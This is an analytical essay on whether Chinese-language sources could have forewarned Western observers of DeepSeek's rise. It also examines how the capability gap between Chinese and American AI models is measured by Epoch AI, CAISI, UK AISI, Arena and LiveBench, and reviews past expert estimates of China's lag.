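The advantage was smallest when it came to DeepSeek's aims. In May 2023 Liang told Yu, "We're going to do AGI", and said that he would not build applications first and meant to share most of his results publicly. Xu had reported the AGI plan in English five weeks earlier. DeepSeek's Hugging Face page also describes the company in English as "dedicated to making AGI a reality". The Chinese interview made it clearer that Liang was serious, but start-ups often announce huge ambitions, so it would have been reasonable to discount his.

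The Chinese interviews were much better on hiring. Liang said he filled core technical positions mainly with new graduates and people one or two years out of university, and that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. English readers had to wait for ChinaTalk to learn this from him, though they could have worked out some of it from the author lists of DeepSeek's papers. The Hoover Institution did so in a 2025 white paper that traced 211 of the 223 people named on five of those papers, but its researchers collected their data in February 2025, when DeepSeek had already drawn wide attention. It's also unclear whether the information would have raised or lowered a forecast of DeepSeek's progress. Yu suggested to Liang that the top 50 people in the field might not be working for Chinese companies, and a Western analyst who believed the same could have read Liang's answer as a reason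 to expect less from DeepSeek.

Reporting on chips makes the strongest case for reading Chinese sources. High-Flyer had built a computing cluster with 1,100 GPUs and then another with about 10,000 A100s. It began the second in 2021, before the export controls. Yu cited a Chinese business publication's report that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs, and added that High-Flyer had the computing power to train its own ChatGPT earlier than many large companies did. Someone who read this in May 2023 knew that an obscure fund had the equipment to compete. The exact number of A100s is uncertain, since Wikipedia's *DeepSeek-LLM* gives 5,000 for the same cluster in 2022.

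By late November 2024 the figure of 10,000 had also been published in English, along with a much higher one. ChinaTalk reported a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Hopper chips, and called this "orders of magnitude" more computing power. That was an overstatement, since five times as many chips, each perhaps three times as fast, would give about 15 times the power, or little more than one order of magnitude. Still, anyone who took Patel's guess seriously had less reason to be surprised by R1 in January.

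The July 2024 interview also contains a hint about method. Asked about the path to AGI, Liang named three bets: mathematics and code, models that handle more than text, and language itself. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go, a closed system in which a program can check its own answers and might reach a high level of intelligence by learning from itself. DeepSeek later trained R1 in a similar way, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Liang made the comparison two months before OpenAI released its preview of o1. An expert might have noticed the hint, but a translator without technical training would probably have taken it for a general remark.

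Liang gave readers reasons for doubt as well. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much computing as the best in the world because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data:

2 × 2 = 4 times the computing for the same result

Mok took the number from ChinaTalk and describes it as a fourfold "compute disadvantage" in a discussion of the effects of export controls. Liang was talking about a gap in efficiency, or how much a laboratory gets out of its chips, and better methods can close that gap without more chips. Mok had an adequate translation, so the mistake seems to have been one of technical interpretation.

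Liang did say that the ban on advanced chips was DeepSeek's main problem and that money never had been. He did not predict when DeepSeek would match OpenAI. A reader fluent in Chinese who believed in the export controls could have found the interview reassuring.

DeepSeek also surprised people in China, who could read all of this in their own language. Yu wrote in 2024 that DeepSeek was often forgotten among the large-model start-ups and that its price cuts had come as a surprise. Caixin Global recalled in April 2025 that few people had imagined a quantitative fund would produce this kind of innovation. If the language barrier explained the West's surprise, people in China should have been much better prepared.

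Language was also only a small obstacle once people wanted the information. Exovera dated its 18-page profile of DeepSeek 31 January 2025, four days after the sell-off. The profile covers the company's shareholders, subsidiaries and staff, and draws largely on Chinese registers and news. An organisation with staff who read Chinese could therefore have produced most of it at any time in 2024 if a customer had asked, but few people were asking. On ChinaTalk's archive page, the translation of 9 December has 47 likes, and an article of 12 January about what made DeepSeek special has 51. *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss*, from 26 January, has 280.

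### Two arguments about missed signs

Calvello argues that R1 "should not have caught anybody off guard". He counts more than ten DeepSeek research papers before January 2025, posts on X and YouTube from October 2023, listings on Hugging Face from December 2023, and many Reddit threads in which programmers praised the models. Anyone who read English could have read all of this. He points out that equity analysts are supposed to read technical publications because they base their recommendations partly on them. He blames the surprise on three beliefs: that the American lead was insurmountable, that raising the most money would protect a company from rivals, and that chip controls would hold China back.

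Calvello's evidence is uneven. The papers are excellent evidence because they contain designs and scores that a specialist could test. But he also cites an obscure blog from mid-2024 that called DeepSeek a "game-changer" and predicted it would play a crucial role in the future of AI. Bloggers write this about nearly every AI company, so the post would not have helped anyone choose between them. Calvello also says little about the skill needed to interpret the papers. A portfolio manager reading the V2 paper would have needed an engineer to explain why compressed memory mattered for Nvidia's sales.

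The Cipher Brief's commentary finds most of the missed signs in Chinese-language sources. It says that Chinese media ran glowing profiles of DeepSeek in 2023, which described its pursuit of AGI, its strategic location in Zhongguancun, the Beijing district often called China's Silicon Valley, and its "massive" office of 1,950 square meters. The commentary argues for watching Hangzhou because the city reimburses AI developers for up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) of computing a year, the largest such program in the country.

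Commentary has cited two cities more than 1,000 kilometers apart, Hangzhou and Beijing, as signs of DeepSeek's promise. DeepSeek has its headquarters in Hangzhou and a subsidiary in Zhongguancun, Beijing. The Jamestown Foundation reports that High-Flyer's AI company secured a research site of about 2,000 square meters in Zhongguancun in November 2023, presumably the same office. Some Chinese forum users think Beijing is DeepSeek's true research base, but nobody has substantiated that. The Cipher Brief's only mistake about the location is to present the subsidiary's address as the company's. Both locations are weak signs of promise, because Zhongguancun and Hangzhou are two of the most obvious places in China to put an AI company. Google, Intel and an Alibaba subsidiary share the Beijing address.

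The office was also fairly ordinary. Exovera puts DeepSeek's research and development staff at 139, which would give each person about 14 square meters if they all worked there. A careful analyst who checked the register would have underestimated the company's size, because it lists only four people with social insurance at the Hangzhou parent and 14 at the Beijing subsidiary. The Cipher Brief does not show that DeepSeek ever received a computing voucher, and a company with its own cluster needed vouchers less than most.

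Oddly, the commentary omits High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s, the one Chinese-language detail that set the firm apart. It does mention that SemiAnalysis had published several pieces about DeepSeek, which supports Calvello's argument more than the case for Chinese media.

Calvello is right that English sources were enough to learn what DeepSeek's models could do and what it charged for them. Chinese sources held more about the organisation behind the models, as The Cipher Brief correctly says, and a government would need such sources to find promising laboratories before they had released anything. In 2023, when there were few models to test, DeepSeek's stock of chips was probably the best sign of its promise in any language. After V2, far more of the useful evidence was in English.

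### How many other developers looked as promising

The people who compiled these signs already knew that DeepSeek had succeeded. This invites hindsight bias, the tendency to see past signs as clearer than they were at the time. *Why DeepSeek shouldn't have been a surprise* (Choudhury, Balasubramanian and Xu, 2025) makes the strongest claim, that management theory could have predicted that a challenger like DeepSeek would "inevitably come along". The theory is about cheap products that are adequate but not the best, so it doesn't fit a model that matched o1 well. It also doesn't specify which company the challenger would be or when it would appear.

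To correct for hindsight, we need a base rate, meaning how often something happens across all comparable cases, including the forgotten ones. The natural comparison is the "hundred model war" (百模大战), the Chinese press's name for the rush of companies that launched language models after ChatGPT. Lin (2023) described these companies in *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, published in English by the Chinese outlet TMTPost in June 2023. Lin wrote that their models were much alike and that, despite the launch events, none was ready for commercial use. Western analysts who discounted another enthusiastic profile that summer had good reason, especially if they remembered Wu Dao 2.0, a 2021 Chinese model that had turned out to be a false alarm.

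We can at least count how many organisations shared some of DeepSeek's signs. The figures below come from the Jamestown Foundation and Yu.

| Sign | How many shared it |
|---|---|
| National "high-tech enterprise" in Zhejiang province, 2023 | 13,191 companies |
| Hangzhou "innovative medium and small enterprise" | 1,274 companies |
| Drafter of the data security standard | 30 organisations |
| Leading large-model start-up, July 2024 | 7 companies |
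| More than 10,000 GPUs in China, spring 2023 | At most 5 companies |

The official labels are too broad to be useful for this purpose. An analyst who flagged every high-tech enterprise would have had 13,191 companies to investigate in Zhejiang province alone. Filtering by chip stock cuts the list to five. The others named or implied were large companies that analysts already watched, such as Baidu, so High-Flyer would have stood out.

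Flattering press coverage lies somewhere in between. In June 2023 *“超级VC”,又回来了!* (“The ‘super VC’ is back!”), an article on a Chinese investment site, reported that MiniMax had raised more than $250 million at a valuation of over $1.2 billion, with Tencent among the investors. At about the same time, Liang was telling Yu that venture capitalists did not want to fund pure research. A ranking of Chinese start-ups by money and excitement would have put MiniMax well above DeepSeek. Another celebrated entrant, Light Years Beyond, had $50 million from its founder, Wang Huiwen, who had helped build Meituan. He withdrew within months, and Meituan took over the company for nothing. Even so, the company was not a clear failure, because Meituan later developed a strong model of its own.

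The success rate depends almost entirely on which developers we count. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Meituan were the five Chinese developers that beat the best American open-weight model in the December 2025 ranking from Meinhardt and colleagues. If the hundred model war had involved exactly 100 developers, the success rate would be 5%. If we count only the seven start-ups that Yu considered in July 2024, and assume that the six besides DeepSeek were the "tigers" listed by Meinhardt and colleagues, three of the seven succeeded, or 43%.

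Neither number is a proper base rate. "Hundred" was a slogan, and the seven start-ups had already outlasted many competitors, so counting only them makes success look too common. The rate also depends on how success is defined. MiniMax is missing from that ranking, but an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu reports that it and Zhipu have both floated on the stock market. A proper base rate would require collecting the profiles that Chinese media published in 2023, scoring them without knowing what happened next, and then following every company. Without that work, nobody can say how many developers with equally glowing profiles achieved little, only that DeepSeek's coverage in 2023 was not exceptional.

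The objection from hindsight gets weaker as January 2025 approaches. In mid-2023 an analyst would have had to single out DeepSeek from many companies, mainly because of its chips. A year later it was one of seven start-ups, and the only one whose prices had forced the giants to respond. After the R1-Lite preview, analysts no longer had to pick a winner from press profiles, because DeepSeek had shown the kind of model that would cause the shock. They still didn't know how good the full version would be or whether investors would care.

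## How the distance between Chinese and American models is measured

In March 2026, Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one and called the gap "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). On 1 May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the government, put the best Chinese model it had tested about eight months behind. Both reports were in English, yet someone who had read only one would have been surprised by the other. Much of the change in estimates of China's position comes from choices about what to measure and in which units.

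### How one launch moves the gap by months

Most published figures are backward-looking gaps, the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. Before R1, OpenAI briefed officials on a forward-looking gap, the time until a rival would match its new model. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls estimating a forward-looking gap a forecasting exercise, because it depends on assumptions about chips, talent and future rates of progress.

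Even the backward-looking gap is hard to measure, because laboratories improve their models constantly but release them only every few weeks or months. The dates and scores below come from Epoch AI, a research group whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score.

| Release date | Model | Country | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | United States | 150.0 |
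| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 153.5 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | United States | 157.7 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | China | 149.9 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | China | 151.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | 159.4 |

On 19 April, the best Chinese model in this table was GLM-5.1. The first American model to score at least as high was GPT-5, which had come out 255 days earlier, so the backward-looking gap was 8.4 months. The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored higher than GPT-5. The first American model to match it was Gemini 3 Pro, released 153 days earlier. Kimi K2.6 scored only 1.7 points higher than GLM-5.1, but it reduced the gap to 5.0 months.

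GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later and raised the American lead over Kimi K2.6 from 6.1 points to 7.8. The backward-looking gap stayed at five months, because it depends only on when American models passed Kimi K2.6's level.

To estimate a forward-looking gap from the same data, we have to guess how fast Chinese models will improve. They gained about 1.1 points a month between DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, and Kimi K2.6. At that pace, a Chinese model would match GPT-5.5 Pro after about seven months. If we instead start the trend with Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025, the pace is about 0.65 points a month and the estimate is twelve months.

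scaling01's article contains a similar spread. It puts Kimi K3 about five months behind on the backward-looking measure, but expects Chinese models to need 11 months from the launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to match it, with a range of roughly nine to 14. The five months also depend on a choice of method. scaling01 got 4.4 to 5.3 months by matching Kimi K3 to the nearest American models above and below it, and 6.1 months by fitting a smooth trend line to each country's best models.

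According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American AI leaders and policymakers "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Such estimates can't offer much comfort, because they describe the latest Chinese model, not the next one. As the April example shows, the measured gap can shrink from eight months to five in a day.

### How item response theory puts models on one scale

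Models rarely all take the same tests, and 60% on a hard test can be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Epoch and CAISI both deal with this through item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has a capability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, the chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

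p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. A statistical program searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, equal e^(θ − δ). CAISI stretches the scale so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, as chess ratings do:

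odds for model A ÷ odds for model B = 10^((A's points − B's points) / 400)

A lead of 200 points multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, about 3.2. CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times DeepSeek's odds (10^1.15 ≈ 14).

The factor of 14 applies to the odds of success, not the probability. If V4 Pro solves a task half of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 61%, and on an easy one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time, it should reach 99%. The same difference in capability appears as 51 percentage points on the hard task and nine on the easy one, so a benchmark of mostly easy questions will make almost any gap look small.

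The ECI works with scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Besides a difficulty, each benchmark has a slope, which reflects how sharply its scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This gives more weight to benchmarks that separate strong models from weak ones than to benchmarks on which all models score about the same. Both versions still combine many skills into one number, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill well.

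The scores also change as new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 144.6 points in one Epoch table and 146.5 in another. American scores changed too, so V3.2 falls just short of two OpenAI models from April 2025 in both tables, and its lag in months stays the same. The margins of error are wide. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, or from below GPT-5 to almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro. The gap is probably less uncertain than these ranges suggest, because the same shortage of test results affects neighboring models in similar ways.

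### The main series and their results

Epoch AI has the longest series that directly compares Chinese and American models. In that series, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Epoch also compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights.

CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking that November. Neither report gave a lag in months. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* matched that model to an American one. It didn't give the lag either, but the lag can be calculated from the two models' release dates.

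The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the hacking skills of frontier models since 2023, and the best have always been closed. It also measures how far open-weight models trail them, partly because the lag gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar skills but without the same safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* used other organisations' data on general capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used the institute's own tests, which consisted of 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and simulated networks that a model had to attack without help. One of those attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

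| Source | Date | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and best American models on the ECI | Seven months on average, between four and 14 |
| NIST | September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 and the best American model | American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| UK AISI | December 2025 | Open and closed models, general capability | Four to eight months |
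| CAISI | December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking and American models | Best Chinese model yet, but behind GPT-5 |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Best open and best closed models on the ECI | Four months and eight points on average |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models on Arena | 2.7% |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About eight months |
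| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | Level with GPT-5.2, about six months older |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking only | Four to seven months, against six to ten for most of 2025 |

Comparing open models with closed ones is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and OpenAI has released open ones. The two comparisons are now similar only because the best open models are Chinese.

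Epoch's figures of four months and eight points are consistent because the American frontier advanced unevenly, and a follower can be many points behind a frontier that has just risen quickly while trailing it by only a few months. Closed models took eight and a half months to climb the eight points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but the frontier rose nearly eight points in under four months, from about 150 in mid-November 2025 to 157.7 by early March.

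UK AISI's range of four to seven months is a little generous to DeepSeek. On the short tasks, V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier. In the long network attack, it was more than seven months behind, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking skill even when it was new. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from few exercises, and says its set-up probably underestimated open models slightly.

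The results for GLM-5.2 are firmer. On the short tasks, UK AISI found that its hacking skills were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and CAISI's own tests matched it to the same model. Because the two organisations used largely different tests, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. UK AISI's figures have also been fairly steady. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that one of its officials, Andrew Strait, had said in June 2026 that open models might be five to seven months behind.

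### Why 2.7% and eight months can describe the same spring

Stanford's 2.7% came from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. If the leader has 1,500 points, for example, a model 2.7% behind has about 1,460. Under the formula CAISI also uses, a 40-point lead gives odds of about 1.26 to 1, so people would prefer the leader's answer slightly more often, about 56% of the time.

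A percentage of such a rating means little, because the zero point is arbitrary. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro's rating is 37% below GPT-5.5's. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every model, all the predicted chances would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 20%. Comparing 2.7% with eight months is therefore misleading, partly because the units differ but mainly because the percentage could be almost any size, depending on where the zero point is set.

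Votes and tests also measure different things. Most people ask a chatbot for things that many models do well, then choose partly by style. They can't easily tell which model would find a flaw in a web browser or finish a week of programming. Preference votes are good evidence about which product people will like, and therefore about competition for customers, but much weaker evidence about the hardest tasks, which are the ones that worry national security officials.

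The choice of tasks matters just as much in ordinary tests. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking could be used to argue either that China had caught up or that it was far behind. The model came within half a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge, and beat it on problems from a high-school mathematics tournament. But it solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

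Indexes that combine many tests also give different gaps. scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind on the index from Artificial Analysis, a testing company, and between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness. If the trend lines are extended, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never do on the ECI.

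### CAISI's eight months and DeepSeek's two

The main challenge to CAISI's figure comes from DeepSeek's own technical report. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The scores show where the other six months come from:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
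|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | No result |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81% | 74% | 73% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate science questions | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| FrontierScience | Expert science problems | 79% | 74% | 74% |
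| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 93% |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on tests of hacking, program rewriting and abstract reasoning, and by no more than seven on any other test. CAISI weights five fields equally, and in this table hacking and abstract reasoning have only one test each. If we average the differences by field, those two tests account for 72% of the total gap. This figure is rough, because CAISI's calculation uses odds and includes some older benchmarks. But a different, equally defensible list of tests could clearly have given a shorter lag.

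Another reason for doubt is that outsiders can't check PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. CAISI also belongs to a government with an interest in the result. When NIST announced the first DeepSeek evaluation, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it was clear that "American AI dominates".

CAISI defends its choice of benchmarks by saying that it committed to them in advance rather than selecting them by their results. It also gave the models the same budgets and tools, ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. These good precautions answer the charge that CAISI picked the tests on which DeepSeek did badly. But how much weight hacking should get relative to mathematics still depends on the reader's purpose, and a government agency concerned with security has a reason to care about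 hacking.

An important advantage of undisclosed tests is that developers can't train their models on the questions or tune them to the scoring. In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark suspects that this kind of tuning inflated Kimi K3's scores. He calls it "benchmaxxing" and treats brittleness in a model with very strong scores as a sign of it. CAISI made a similar observation about GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard programming benchmarks, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test.

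V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 44% on PortBench. The gap is weaker evidence of tuning to the public benchmark than it seems, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a similar drop, from 73% to 41%. Unless OpenAI tuned its small model to the same degree, the likelier explanation is that PortBench is harder and exposes weaknesses that SWE-Bench Verified no longer does.

A later CAISI result also shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of tests. In July CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which suggests that China had gained two months since the V4 Pro report. Part of that gain could easily come from a change of tests, because CAISI had left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's three weak spots. On the seven software, science and mathematics benchmarks used for both Chinese models, their scores differ by about two points at most, which is within the margins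 of error. There was some real progress, since GLM-5.2 was better at hacking.

CAISI's eight-month figure for the lag is still more informative than DeepSeek's two-month figure, because DeepSeek chose which results to report. But CAISI's figure is best read as the lag on difficult tasks, especially those that take many steps, rather than on everything a model can do.

### Models that nobody outside the company can test

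All of these series depend on which models developers make available for testing. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. A gap calculated from announcement dates omits those six weeks.

Chinese companies also use their models before release, so release delays affect the measured gap only if they differ between the two countries. scaling01 thinks American laboratories test more thoroughly for safety, which could add about a month to the real gap. The analyst also argued in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty, and that nobody would have said China was catching up if they had released them. This may be right, but it relies on inference about unreleased models, and the same argument could be used to explain away almost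 any narrowing of the public gap.

Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, while the best American model may be available only to its developer's staff. American developers therefore hold some of the missing information about the gap, and reading more Chinese sources would not supply it.

### The readings from autumn 2026

The smallest gap reported in the autumn was 3%, a figure that spread quickly through the Chinese press. It comes from a 5 October report by Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, as described in *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Lea used LiveBench, which ranks models on questions and puzzles. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model.

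Lea put the gap at about 15% early in the year and 9% in May. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives his June figure. The May figure is more than three times what Stanford found on Arena in March, which again shows that percentages depend on the test.

LiveBench scores have a true zero, so a percentage gap makes more sense for them than for Arena ratings. But the scores can't go above 100, which limits how far apart the best models can score. DeepSeek's model was 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's was 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's model missed about 14% more points. Lea also noted that only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

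Mozilla, the non-profit that makes the Firefox browser, published an estimate on 15 September that the best open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla fitted a trend to data from METR, a research organisation that measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete take a person. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Still, the data came from METR, and the result is close to Epoch's figure of four months.

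*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a more pessimistic figure in its headline on 27 November, a lag of "up to nine months". The headline describes something that may happen, so it is a forecast and does not contradict Mozilla's or Lea's measurements.

The narrowing is probably real, because it also appears when the same organisation repeats its own measurement. UK AISI estimated a gap of six to ten months, then four to seven months about a year later, so the middle of its range fell by two or three months. Estimates for Chinese models released between April and July 2026 vary by more than that depending on the method, from less than two months to about eight. Unless two published estimates used the same method, most of the difference between them therefore probably comes from the method. But the choice of method can't account for everything.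 The largest gap Epoch has found since 2023 is 14 months, so an estimate that put China two or three years behind during that period was well outside the measured range.

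## Expert estimates of China's lag, with and without Chinese sources

If the West misjudged Chinese AI because too few people there read Chinese, those who do should have judged it better. Estimates published at the time allow a rough test, because hindsight can't have improved them.

### Ding and Xiao's study of 26 models

Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, and Jenny Xiao, a political scientist then at Columbia University, were among the first to study Chinese language models in detail for English readers. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) examined 26 of the most significant models released between 2020 and 2022, judged by size and the amount of computing used to train them. They recorded each model's developers, funding, data, hardware, test results and access rules. They also interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories,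 some of whom had worked on the models, and read discussions on WeChat and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Most of this research required knowledge of Chinese.

Ding and Xiao concluded from test results and model size that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the best Western ones. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0, for example, had set a record on SuperGLUE, an English test of language understanding. Size was a poor guide. Huawei's PanGu-α had 207 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, but Huawei stopped training early, after using little more than a fifth of GPT-3's computing. Ding and Xiao reported this themselves, and noted that the race to build larger models had slowed once DeepMind showed that more training data could matter as much as size.

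The study was a mixed guide to which developers would succeed. Ding and Xiao devoted a section to three government-sponsored laboratories, none of which is among the five developers that had beaten the best American open-weight model by December 2025. Three of those five, Alibaba, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Meituan, appear in their list of models, though Meituan's entry was a tiny model that took a few minutes to train on a single chip. The other two, DeepSeek and Moonshot, did not exist in the years the study covers.

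Chinese sources also let Ding and Xiao correct the claim, made in some Western accounts, that Chinese AI organisations did not discuss ethics. They found such discussions in the papers or announcements for 12 of the 26 models. The study cites a 2020 essay by Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the accounts that made the claim.

### Wu Dao 2.0, a false alarm

In the summer of 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of the three government-sponsored laboratories, announced Wu Dao 2.0. BAAI said the model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. English-language reports called it the largest language model ever trained, and a Forbes headline described it as "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China".

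Ding and Xiao found several problems with the claim. Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of separate models, while reporters had described one system that could do everything from writing to protein folding. The largest language model the study lists in the family had 198 billion parameters, about a ninth of the advertised 1.75 trillion. BAAI had published no paper that clearly described a model that large. BAAI's comparisons with GPT-3 were also unreliable, because it may have worded the test questions differently.

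This is a good example of Chinese sources improving a judgment. For the last two points, Ding and Xiao cite BAAI's own Chinese-language announcement. But an engineer who read only English also had reason for doubt, because a parameter count without a paper or test results is weak evidence of what a model can do.

### What Ding expected in 2023

Ding thought the excitement over Wu Dao 2.0 was typical. In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, he said the most consistent Western misconception was overestimating Chinese AI. He traced it partly to China's 2017 national AI plan. Many Western observers had called the plan a "Sputnik moment" and assumed that a country with such a plan must already be a leader.

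Ding also thought analysts were wrong to judge China by its research spending, patents and top scientists, which indicate how well a country invents. He cared more about diffusion, the spread of a technology through the whole economy, where China looked mediocre. For example, about 100 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 400 in the United States.

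In the same interview, Ding said Chinese laboratories had needed one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, which dates from May 2020. The release dates in his study with Xiao roughly support this. Inspur's Yuan 1.0, the first model on their list trained with more computing than GPT-3, came out 16 months after it. Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, trained with about as much computing as GPT-3, came out after 19 months. Ding's figure covers only this past case, so it is not an estimate of China's lag in June 2023.

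Ding was right that American laboratories would keep setting the direction. He said OpenAI and DeepMind had the freedom to explore, while Chinese laboratories had revenue targets and invested in an approach after someone else had shown that it worked. This fits Epoch AI's finding that every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

He was too pessimistic about training methods. He had found nothing in the 26 models like OpenAI's InstructGPT, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback, and he suspected the technique required know-how that engineers could not get from a paper. Any shortage of such know-how was brief, since by January 2025 DeepSeek had matched o1 with a different form of reinforcement learning.

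He also expected censorship to push Chinese companies away from public chatbots and toward business software. But Recorded Future, an American security intelligence company, reported in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) that ByteDance's Doubao models had over 60 million monthly users by November 2024. In January 2026, leading Chinese researchers listed sales to businesses among the industry's weak points.

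Ding's worst mistake was saying that open-source techniques, which spread a technology faster, "aren't available to Chinese companies right now". This was doubtful even in 2023, because his own study listed GLM-130B, from August 2022, as an open model that users could download if they applied. Alibaba began releasing its Qwen models openly on 3 August 2023, about two months after the interview. Chinese developers later overtook American ones in open-weight models.

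Ding's general warning was sound for the period he had studied, when Wu Dao 2.0 had achieved little and Baidu's Ernie Bot was weaker than ChatGPT. But it was misleading about the next 18 months. Anyone who accepted it would have had one more reason to doubt DeepSeek, and after R1 Ding admitted that he had misjudged China's capacity for such breakthroughs.

### "Two years", from Alibaba's chairman

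Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, had access to Chinese information that was about as good as anyone's. In a podcast published on 3 April 2024, he estimated that Chinese firms were two years behind their US peers in AI development (Le 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*). Tsai said that American chip restrictions had "definitely affected" Chinese companies, including his own. He expected China to learn to make advanced chips itself, but only in the long term.

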